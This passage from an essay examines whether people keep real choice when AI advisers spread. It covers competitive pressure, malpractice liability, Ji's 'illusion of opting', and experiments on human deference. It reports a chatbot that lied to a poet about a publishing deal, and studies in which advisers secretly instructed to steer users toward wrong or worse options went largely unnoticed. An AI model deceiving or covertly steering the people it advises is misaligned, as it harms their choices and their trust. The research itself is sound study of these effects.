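and this leaves both worse off if *b* < *c*. The middle term is the competitive pressure, which is 3 here. An observer would see both analysts using the system in either version, so high uptake does not show that users are glad to have it.

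The employer could remove the pressure to use the system by judging candidates partly on unaided work. If that lowered a sole user's chance of being chosen to 65%, the system would no longer be worth using unless it had some other benefit, and both candidates could abstain. Workers could also refuse together, as some critics of smart drugs have proposed, but Erler doubts that enough of them would join.

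The model also shows how a useful aid can serve people unequally. Suppose both analysts get the benefit of 3, but one of them loses 5 by giving up her independence, perhaps because she is still learning the job. She will use the system anyway, since abstaining alone would leave her with 2. She ends up with 3 and her rival with 6. Now suppose instead that she can't afford the system. Then she gets 2 and her rival gets 9, so together they have more than before, but she has lost more than half of what she could expect. In Erler's terms, only the analyst who uses the system despite her loss is coerced.

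### When declining could be negligent

The analysts put pressure on each other, and courts could put similar pressure on doctors. InSight+ (2012) quotes a report that predicted pressure to permit, encourage "or even obligate" enhancement where it made others safer, as enhancing doctors might. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), make this argument in detail about AI diagnosis in the United States, assuming that a machine has become demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis.

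American malpractice law expects a doctor to show the ordinary skill and judgment of a reasonably competent doctor in a similar position. In a growing number of states, she can't defend an outdated method just by showing that it is customary. Froomkin and colleagues conclude that once AI was clearly shown to diagnose better than doctors, courts in these states would treat failure to use it as negligence. Cost would be a weak excuse, because a clinic can send its scans to a program running elsewhere, and failing to use an MRI scanner is already malpractice in many cases even though one can cost $3 million. In states where custom still counts, the legal pressure to use AI would come later, when most specialists had adopted it.

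A doctor who consulted the machine would then find it hard to disagree with it. Froomkin and colleagues say that she would take a "terrible malpractice risk" by overriding a system with a much better record than hers. Suppose she is 90% sure that the machine has missed a tumour. If she cared only about lawsuits, she would still follow it, even though the patient would probably come to harm, because she could say that she relied on the best method available. Overriding it would leave a 10% chance that she was wrong and had to explain in court why she thought she knew better.

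The law would not require her to do so. She would still have a duty to step in if she believed the machine's diagnosis was wrong, and following an absurd one could be gross negligence. But Froomkin and colleagues expect patients to have much more trouble proving that a doctor should have overruled a plausible diagnosis. Her incentive to defer would therefore be strongest when the machine made an error that only a good doctor would notice.

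They see much good in this pressure because it would push doctors towards a method that saves lives, but they worry about later patients. If doctors always act on the machine's diagnoses, the records used to train the next version will contain few other diagnoses. If the machine consistently misread some set of symptoms, those records might never include the evidence needed to correct it.

They consider protecting doctors who override the machine, except in cases of gross negligence. This would make it safer for doctors to disagree, but doctors would also overrule the machine more often when its diagnosis is correct. They prefer requiring both the machine and a meaningful review by a doctor. They concede that this would be expensive and that some patients might not be able to afford the care.

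Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, disagrees about how easily a duty to use AI arises, at least in English law. AI already outperforms doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but she argues that better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to use it. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. It may also help most patients while misdiagnosing more of those who are poorly represented in its training data, such as racial minorities or people with rare conditions. Berz would recognise a duty only if regulators had approved the tool, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidelines in England) had endorsed it, and doctors had enough information to judge its limits.

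Once those conditions hold, however, Berz also puts the burden on a doctor who declines the tool to explain why, and "mere unease" would not be enough. Good explanations include evidence that the tool is biased, a patient unlike those it was designed for, or a patient's informed refusal. The patient could therefore still refuse without giving the court a reason, but the doctor could not. That seems reasonable, since the patient bears the risk, but it means the doctor's use of the tool is no longer voluntary in the ordinary sense.

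### Ji's illusion of opting

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, writes about people who are still working out what they want, unlike doctors and analysts, who at least know what they are aiming for. Ji begins with a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poetry. A chatbot praised his poems for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet the agent. When nobody came, he printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

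Ji's central distinction comes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about "big decisions", which change a person, are hard to undo, and leave her aware of the life she didn't choose. Ullmann-Margalit described three ways of entering a new life. In *opting*, a person faces the change and takes it up as her own. In *converting*, something overrides her agency and gives her a new outlook. In *drifting*, she enters the new life through circumstances or a series of small steps.

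Suppose a shop assistant wonders whether to become a nurse. She opts if she spends a week on a ward, considers what she would give up, and decides to go ahead. In Ji's version of conversion, a careers app keeps telling her she is a born nurse, and she comes to regard this as her own ambition before she has had a chance to test it. She drifts if the app suggests a free course, then a certificate, then a student loan, and she never notices that she has committed herself. She may be happy as a nurse in all three cases, which Ji distinguishes by how she became one.

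In each case she also clicked "accept" herself. Ji uses the term "illusion of opting" for cases like these, where the outward signs of choice remain but AI has weakened the person's capacity to choose. It can arise even when she has plenty of options and feels no pressure.

According to Ji, this happens partly because AI systems turn an open question into one they can answer. The app might estimate that the shop assistant has a 78% chance of qualifying. The figure could be accurate and useful, but she can't learn from it whether she would want the life of a nurse. Living that life may also change what she wants, which would make it what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. Ji also draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes aspiration as working towards a value one does not yet fully understand. People do this slowly, by trying things and being disappointed.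 A system that offers instant plans and personalised encouragement can cut the process short.

This is a serious problem for London and Heidari's test, which an aid passes if it gives a person a life at least as good by her own considered goals. If the app helped form those goals, passing shows less than it seems to. Ji similarly complains that researchers studying human control usually ask whether the professional still exercises judgment, and less often whether the person being judged can question or change the plan.

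### Why the same advice weighs more on some people

The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai argued that people learn to imagine and pursue a future through role models, institutions and chances to experiment, which are unequally distributed. Ji extends this to AI. Someone with a well-informed family, a professional network and some savings can treat a chatbot's career advice as one opinion among several, but for someone without them, the advice may become "the dominant map of the future".

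People with few other advisers are less likely to discover that the advice is bad, and people with little margin for error lose more by following it. If the shop assistant trains for the wrong job, she may use up her savings or her eligibility for a grant, while a richer student could start again the next year. Both could get the same advice from a system that is equally accurate for each of them, so a test that measured only accuracy would show no inequality.

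Ji proposes three duties for AI systems and the institutions that use them. *Existential honesty* means disclosing what a prediction can't settle, which values shape a recommendation and which alternatives it makes less visible. The careers app would have to tell the shop assistant that its 78% refers to passing exams. *Ecological rationality* means fitting advice to people's actual circumstances, without assuming that everyone has settled preferences or can easily recover from a mistake. The app might suggest a week on a ward before it mentioned a loan. *Counterfactual reparation* means helping people regain options they lost by following bad guidance, for example by keeping records of why the system recommended a course, offering second chances, and supporting a return to an earlier plan.

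The first duty is the easiest to meet and probably the weakest, because a company could satisfy it with a paragraph that nobody reads. The third would be expensive, and proof would be difficult. If the shop assistant drops out after two years, someone has to decide whether the app misled her and what she would have done otherwise.

Ji argues from concepts and cases rather than measurements, and neither of the two main cases shows that someone's capacity to choose became weaker. The guard's story shows how much a lonely person may risk on a chatbot, but the chatbot lied to him, and the lie alone could explain what happened. In the other case, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, just as AI is reducing demand for junior programmers. That student misjudged a changing job market, as students did long before AI.

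Researchers could look for such a change by randomly giving people who are choosing a training course an AI adviser, a human adviser or neither. They could ask people what alternatives they had considered and what they thought they were giving up, and check a year later whether those for whom things went badly had changed their plans. Researchers would need to settle these measures in advance, because the illusion is supposed to feel like real choice, and a critic could otherwise dismiss every satisfied user as deceived.

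### Pressure, benefit and cheap advice

The most direct reply is Erler's argument that pressure to use a technology, a form of indirect coercion, does not by itself justify special safeguards if the technology brings large enough benefits. Erler compares people who refuse smart drugs with "Neo-Luddites", who reject most modern technology. Someone who won't use email or a computer is shut out of many jobs, yet few people think that employers wrong him by expecting him to use them.

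Erler makes exceptions for aids that are unsafe, have other serious side effects, or help people adapt to oppressive conditions. His examples include a pill that makes hundred-hour weeks tolerable, so that eventually everyone has to work them. The last exception could apply to the caseworker with eighty files a day. If the score lets her agency treat that workload as normal, the pressure to use the score is objectionable even on Erler's account. He would also give some protection to people for whom an enhancement is medically risky, but none to those who simply dislike it.

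The severity of the penalty for refusing matters more than whether anyone calls the pressure coercion. An analyst who would miss a promotion but keep a decent job can probably still refuse without serious penalty, while a caseworker who would lose her job cannot. Evidence from workplaces where such tools have spread is needed to establish how often people face penalties that severe.

Another reply is that the analysts' payoffs leave out everyone else. In the version without a benefit, using the system lowers the two analysts' combined payoff by 4. If it also spares their clients losses of 20, the clients have good reason to want them to use it. Froomkin and colleagues cite estimates that doctors make diagnostic errors in 5% to 20% of encounters with patients. A patient might reasonably care more about reducing that figure than about her doctor's freedom to work unaided. Claimants could make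 the same argument for a score that prevented wrongful stops. This reply is convincing where the aid improves decisions, but it doesn't justify leaving the whole burden on the workers, whom an employer could compensate with training time or a lighter caseload.

The third reply, on inequality, is that human experts are expensive and many people have never had a good one. Froomkin and colleagues expect automated diagnosis to cost little per patient once someone has built the system, and any clinic that can send data could use it. They therefore worry that requiring a doctor as well would price some people out. Some theorists hold that extra choice stops being valuable above a certain level. *Do we have too much choice* puts that level close to what well-off people in rich countries have now, so someone with no adviser at all is well below it.

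Ji's argument and this reply can both be right. Suppose that people without an adviser make a bad choice in 40 cases out of 100, and people with good human advisers in 5 (these figures are invented). Both groups then start using a chatbot that gives bad advice in 10 cases out of 100. The first group always follows it, while the second group's advisers catch eight of the ten errors. The chatbot's errors harm the first group five times as often as the second, as Ji would predict. Yet the first group's bad choices have fallen from 40 to 10 and the second's from 5 to 2, so the gap between them has shrunk from 35 to 8.

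The result depends on what the chatbot replaces. A town might have a free advice desk whose staff give bad advice in 8 cases out of 100. If the council closed the desk because residents could ask a chatbot, people who relied on it would go from 8 bad choices in 100 to 10. They would also lose the staff who could have told them when the chatbot was wrong.

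## Experiments on whether advised people still judge for themselves

In the invented town, people with no other adviser always followed the chatbot. Experiments can show how often real people follow such advice and whether, as the permissive view of control predicts, they reject bad advice more often than good.

### Wrong answers from an optional chatbot

The experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) are the closest laboratory match to voluntary use. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

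In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone. Another 238 had a chatbot beside each question and could consult or ignore it. On about half the questions, chosen at random, hidden instructions made the chatbot confidently give the tempting wrong answer.

People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. The 80% may overstate the chatbot's influence, because people may have opened it mainly on puzzles they couldn't solve. The overall results are stronger evidence, because chance decided who had a chatbot and when it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it.

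People with the chatbot could somewhat tell its wrong answers from its right ones. They overrode 20% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so nearly three-quarters of their overrides were of wrong answers. But they overrode too few, accepting 80% of the wrong answers. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% on average, against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong half the time.

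Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out their own. The term slightly overstates the evidence, because the researchers recorded people's answers, not their thoughts. Someone who read the chatbot's reply and found it convincing would have given the same answer as someone who copied it without scrutiny.

A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Time pressure did not clearly make them more credulous, which is mildly reassuring for the office with eighty files a day, though a caseworker's file is not much like a puzzle.

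About a third of the participants in that experiment used the chatbot once or never, and its errors made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Without a time limit, they got 51.5% of the puzzles right. Regular users got 80% right when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong, which averages to about the same. So people could avoid the chatbot's errors by not using it, but they also missed its correct answers.

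### Doctors and teachers with a faulty adviser

Wrong advice can also mislead professionals in their own field, although expertise helps a good deal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

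Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied a system that deteriorates while people are using it. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

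Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have rejected 58% of the recommendations, which is far from blind obedience. But half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the recommendation, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly as the AI got worse. From the second block onwards, these participants would have done better without the AI.

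Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes. Participants lost confidence in their own classifications sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they questioned their own judgment instead of the system's. That would have been understandable, given the advertised 96% and the lack of feedback on which answers were right.

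A real system would seldom fail this fast or this completely, and a slower decline would be harder to spot. But a doctor in a clinic could also examine the patient, which might reveal the error.

In both medical experiments, the advice was about something hard to see or hear. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a much easier task. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw only one. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the other half that an AI system had.

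When the 5 was three points too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. Those who thought an AI had given it ended up 0.3 points further away, which is 22% more and a tenth of the original error. The AI label made no significant difference when the 5 was too generous, so the extra deference appeared only where it harmed the student. It was concentrated among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees, or felt confident with technology, though these comparisons between groups are less certain.

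The label may not have been the main problem, though. Teachers who saw a plainly wrong grade attributed to a colleague still left nearly half of the error in place when the grade was too harsh and about two-thirds when it was too generous. Comparisons between people's deference to AI and an ideal of independent judgment should also consider how much people defer to each other's advice.

An agency that monitors only overall accuracy can also miss a drop in the share of errors people catch. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people checking the work of AI systems, some with AI assistance. The assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. According to Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, a newsletter article about the study,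 people caught 36.7% of the errors alone and 20.6% with assistance. Their overall scores stayed close, at 62.5% alone and 61.7% or 64.5% with assistance, because the assistants helped on items the AI had got right.

### A coin flip behind fifty analyses

All these tasks had right answers, unlike many consequential decisions. Experts who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) by asking fifty specialists in causal inference (statistical methods for estimating what effect something had) to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

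The participants worked for an invented farming cooperative. Some of its members had signed up for an advice service, and the board would extend the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. Before recommending whether to roll it out or discontinue it, each analyst had to make four choices, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
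- whether to compare how farms changed over time, or compare their results directly and adjust for differences between them;
- whether to estimate the effect on the enrolled farms or on all members;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

A competent analyst could defend either option each time, but the choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). That was enough to make the estimate cross the board's threshold.

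A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. Participants didn't know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side but stay honest, not alter the data, and switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option, as the German site KIberblick explains in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

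Participants took the agent's side on 86% of the four analytical choices. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, so 86% needs some translation. Call the options A and B. Let $q_A$ be the share of people who choose A when their agent favours A, and $q_B$ the share who choose B when it favours B. The agent's effect on the chance of choosing A is $q_A-(1-q_B)$. With equal numbers on each side, the 86% is the average of $q_A$ and $q_B$, so

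$$\text{effect}=q_A+q_B-1=2\times0.86-1=0.72$$

Herdağdelen and colleagues report this as a 72-point effect. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, about 72% of the choices would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently, so they tracked the coin in the sense used in work on meaningful human control. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and half of those choices matched the agent's side by luck, which brings the total that matched to 86% (72 + 14).

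The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation. It raised the share choosing the favoured option by 17 percentage points. If the preference had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.069), which misses the usual 5% threshold. A trial of fifty people could easily fail to detect a real effect of this size. Participants were also 23 percentage points more likely to recommend an option that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but the evidence for this was weaker still (*p* = 0.110).

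The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier choices. Knowing only which sides it had favoured on those choices, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common one. They had not planned this analysis, but the result fits the arithmetic of the task, because an analyst who accepts four small shifts in the estimate can then base the recommendation on it in good faith.

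Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent a position.

It is easy to read too much into the 15%, because an analyst who has to justify a statistical method will normally give the reason for it, not the name of whoever suggested it. Failing to recognise an influence on one's own judgment is also not new. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as students. The students admitted it, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on professional judgment.

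The trial has other limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides, so its normal influence may be weaker. Without those instructions, though, the agent still favored certain options, choosing the same five in 91% of runs. The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The late registration casts little doubt on the 72-point effect, but it is another reason for caution about the 17-point one.

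Another eleven people did the task without AI. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, six of their eleven analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The group without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. The difference in flaws is too large to be due to chance. But 新智元 reports that the eleven chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed in skill, habits or motivation from those who used it, and we cannot tell from the trial how many flaws the agent prevented.

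Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat unaided work as the ideal. An analyst might reasonably accept some influence on choices with two defensible answers in return for fewer serious mistakes. The influence matters more when many people use the same model. Fifty independent analysts might disagree about how to weight farms, and a board could learn from that disagreement. If the agent sways them all in the same direction, the board will see agreement that came from the agent rather than from the analysts' separate judgments.

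### Persuaded or deferring

An analyst who took the agent's side may have heard a good argument and agreed with it, as people do with colleagues, while still judging for herself. Or she may have gone along because the agent seemed knowledgeable, and used its argument later when she needed one. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which happened. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along, although they could have been persuaded without saying so.

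A person is persuaded if the reasons influenced her, so that worse reasons would have influenced her less. She defers if the source influenced her and she would have followed it without any reasons. Experiments can separate persuasion from deference by varying either the reasons or the source while keeping the other fixed.

The medical experiments came close to isolating deference because they gave advice without reasons. The heart-sound system gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal", so anyone who changed a classification after seeing it was deferring. Whether deferring was wise depends on what the person knew about the system's accuracy. The Greek experiment kept the advice fixed and changed only its stated source, so the extra 0.3 points must come from the AI label and not from any argument. That figure leaves out most of the trust that teachers place in any proposed grade, because that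 trust was present under both labels.

Another method is to have the adviser promote a worse option. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues did this in an experiment with 233 people, which Nonalgorithmic describes in *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or what to do after a fight with a friend. The researchers had designed one option to be best. Participants then talked to an AI adviser and rated the options again. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option multiplied the odds of participants preferring it by roughly five to eight, yet 76% to 87% of participants still called them helpful.

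Good reasons can't explain that shift, because people moved toward an option that wasn't the best. They may have trusted the adviser, or they may have considered its arguments and found bad ones convincing. Shaw and Nave's puzzles have the same ambiguity, because planted errors show that people failed to respond to good reasons but not why they failed.

To find out, researchers could extend the farming trial. They could give some analysts the agent's preference without an argument, give others a deliberately weak argument, or attribute the same argument to a colleague. The predictions differ:

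| Change to the trial | If analysts are persuaded | If analysts defer to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states its side without arguing | They follow it much less often | They follow it about as often |
| The agent gives a weak argument | They follow it less often | They follow it about as often |
| The same argument comes from a colleague | Little changes | They follow it more or less often, depending on whom they trust |
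| They later face a similar choice without the agent | They apply the same reason where it fits | They have no reason to apply, or apply it where it does not fit |

Real people would fall somewhere in between, and the same analyst might be persuaded about weighting and defer about method.

Even if the agent's reasons persuaded every analyst, the analysts would not have been fully in control of their decisions. Someone who hears only one side's lawyer may reason well and still reach a verdict that depends on which lawyer turned up. The agent in the trial was honest about its own option but rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other, so the reasons each analyst heard depended largely on chance.

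### Where users do steer

The fifty analysts worked on a task that someone else had set, and people who bring their own projects to an AI agent seem to direct it more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

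Users who knew more about their subject got more work out of each instruction. An expert's prompt led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice's. The classifiers found clear evidence of success in 15% of novice sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or better. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. So delegating a lot doesn't have to mean losing control, since the people who delegated most per instruction were also the best at getting what they wanted.

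This is reasonable evidence that people set the goals, but weaker evidence about who shapes the choices made in pursuing them. The farming trial's four choices were about which approach to take, which the coding analysis counts as planning. If an agent proposes an approach and the user types "yes", a transcript can show who agreed to the decision, but only a randomised trial can show what the user would have done if the agent had proposed something else. The execution decisions behind the 20% figure may also include some that matter as much as the plan, as the weighting of farms did.

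Results are similar for conversations about people's own lives. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of users who accepted a chatbot's verdicts on their spending and dating, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or value judgments that are not their own, or leads them to act against their own values. The potential was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

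That rate is low, and most people asking for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet are in no danger of losing their autonomy. But the rate was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where more is at stake. Even at a rate below one in a thousand, a service with a million conversations a day could have hundreds of severe cases daily. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably, so their satisfaction is a poor safeguard. The farming trial would probably have added nothing to the count, because an honest agent arguing for a respectable statistical method does not look like a threat.

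### Judging first, explanations and other remedies

The most popular remedy is to make people reach their own judgment before they see the advice. In the heart-sound trial, participants who had to classify each recording first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's recommendation first. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they got 52% right, against 65% for the other group. They had often classified a recording correctly and then changed their answer after seeing the recommendation.

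In the farming trial, analysts who had already taken a side also often switched when the agent favoured the other. They did so 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them. Having a prior view still seems to have made analysts somewhat less likely to follow the agent, since 60% is well below 86%, but the researchers did not randomly assign who formed one.

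Experts held on to their judgments more firmly in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in its output and with 10% of its correct outputs. After seeing a planted error, they changed only 21% of their own ratings. Of those changes, 17% were in the wrong direction, or about 4% of all the ratings for which they saw a planted error. They also seldom changed their ratings when the system was right, revising only 17% of them. Asking people for a judgment before they see the AI's advice doesn't stop some from abandoning it too easily or others from holding on to it too firmly.

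Judging first may work better if the person who does it does not also make the final decision. Participants in the heart-sound trial had to choose between their own opinion and the machine's, which nobody had to do in the Swedish breast-screening study. Schlicker and colleagues add that judging first might preserve diagnostic skill even if it doesn't help current patients.

Explanations have a mixed record, partly because there are different kinds. Some are arguments for the answer, and the farming agent gave many of these, which participants could repeat. Others direct the user to evidence she can check herself. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited the passages it relied on, in debt cases where the defendant never responded and someone has to check the creditor's documents before the court rules. Its users made 62% fewer errors about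 the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They were also significantly faster on most requirements.

Those figures compare people who had the assistant with people who had none, so some of the gain may come from good answers rather than the citations. Citations could plausibly help here, though, because people can check in a few seconds whether an address is in the document. They can't check in the same way whether to weight farms by production, and a caseworker can't look up whether a man with a score of 87 will turn out to be entitled to his benefits.

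For choices like the analysts', Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Their trial tested neither idea. Giving both arguments would solve the problem of hearing only one side, if the agent argued equally well for each, but the user would still need to weigh them. A test could keep the hidden coin flip and have the agent present both cases before stating its preference. If the 72-point effect then shrank a great deal, one-sided argument was the cause, but if it barely changed, people were following the preference itself.

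The clearest success so far comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. These participants overrode 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the money and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which one helped.

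The heart-sound participants lacked quick feedback, and most caseworkers and doctors lack it too. A benefits agency may not learn for months that it stopped a payment wrongly, if it learns at all. But it could take old files where an appeal or a full investigation has since established the right answer, mix them in among a caseworker's new ones, and tell her straight after each decision whether she and the score were right. She would see for herself which kinds of file the score is wrong about. This would take some hours, and her manager would have to lower her quota to allow for them.

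## Whether people can still refuse once the tool has spread

A caseworker who has learned from such feedback where the score goes wrong must still be able to act on that knowledge. According to the pressure argument, this gets harder as the tool spreads, even if the rules never change. Her employer might mark her down for declining, a court might blame her, she might have lost the skill to decide alone, or the people she deals with might have better software. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers these four possibilities unevenly, and some of it counts against the argument.

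### Employers that count AI use

In the example of two analysts competing for a promotion, each felt pressure to use AI because if only one of them used it, that one would look better. An employer can add to that pressure by rewarding AI use itself. Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that some companies first paid workers more for using AI, and that AI use is now appearing in performance reviews. Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, grades its employees on their AI use but doesn't count the time they save. Tilo (2026) describes a similar link between AI skills and promotion in *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work*.

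Staff may not know that such a requirement exists. *'It basically underlies everything we do in HR'* (Dobson, 2026) covers a report on job descriptions, which found that half of the companies that had added AI requirements to non-technical roles never formally told their employees. A survey asking those employees whether they felt free to decline would probably overstate their freedom, since some might learn of the requirement only when a colleague was promoted instead of them.

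This evidence shows that some employers reward AI use, but not that declining carries a serious penalty, which the pressure argument depends on. A low mark on one item in a performance review might reduce someone's bonus or have no effect. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who declined and compare their later pay, promotions and dismissals with those of similar colleagues who used AI. Such studies seem scarce, as do surveys of whether staff feel free to refuse.

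Many people have not taken up AI at work so far. Littler's *AI at Work*, a podcast by employment lawyers, asks why employees aren't adopting it as quickly as expected. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of physicians reported using AI in their practices, up from 38% a year earlier, according to Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026). About a third still did not use it. The figure covers AI in general, and some of the non-users may have had no tool to refuse.

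*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a clearer case of refusal, in Zhou's own endoscopy unit at Stanford. The unit tried a system that marks possible bowel growths on the doctor's screen. Over three months, doctors found precancerous growths in 40.1% of colonoscopies with the system and 41.8% without it, so the unit stopped using it, though colleagues are still debating the decision. Zhou mentions no penalty for stopping. But the unit decided as a group and could defend its decision with its own figures, which a single doctor who distrusted the system could not have done.

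### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrules the AI

Froomkin and colleagues predicted that doctors would take a legal risk by overriding a better AI system. Verdicts are a poor test of this prediction because most malpractice cases settle out of court and the rest take years. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such experiment, led by Michael Bernstein. More than 1,300 American adults judged a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest, and the researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, and 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding. Cheng and Shroff (2025),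 in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, note that chance could easily explain that difference. But when the AI had found the bleeding that the radiologist missed, 73% sided with the patient. In the chest case, the share rose from about 65% to 79%.

Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Some learned that only 1% of the scans the AI cleared were abnormal. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, just 34% of this group sided with the patient, perhaps because they concluded that the bleeding was very hard to see. Others learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, and they were more forgiving of a radiologist who had dismissed an alarm. A hospital that measures its system's false alarms therefore gives its doctors evidence they can cite in court.

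The order in which the radiologist works also affects whether mock jurors side with the patient. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, published in March 2026, in which the AI again found the bleeding and the radiologist again missed it. In one version, she read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it once before seeing the AI's result and once after. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single reading, and 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading.

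The 53% figure is close to the earlier result for cases without AI, so reading the scan first seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing. Reading first may not help the patient, though, since people who judged first in the heart-sound trial were no more accurate overall. Grayson Baird, who worked on both jury experiments, warns that if disagreeing with AI is too risky, radiologists will go along with its alarms and patients will have follow-up tests they don't need.

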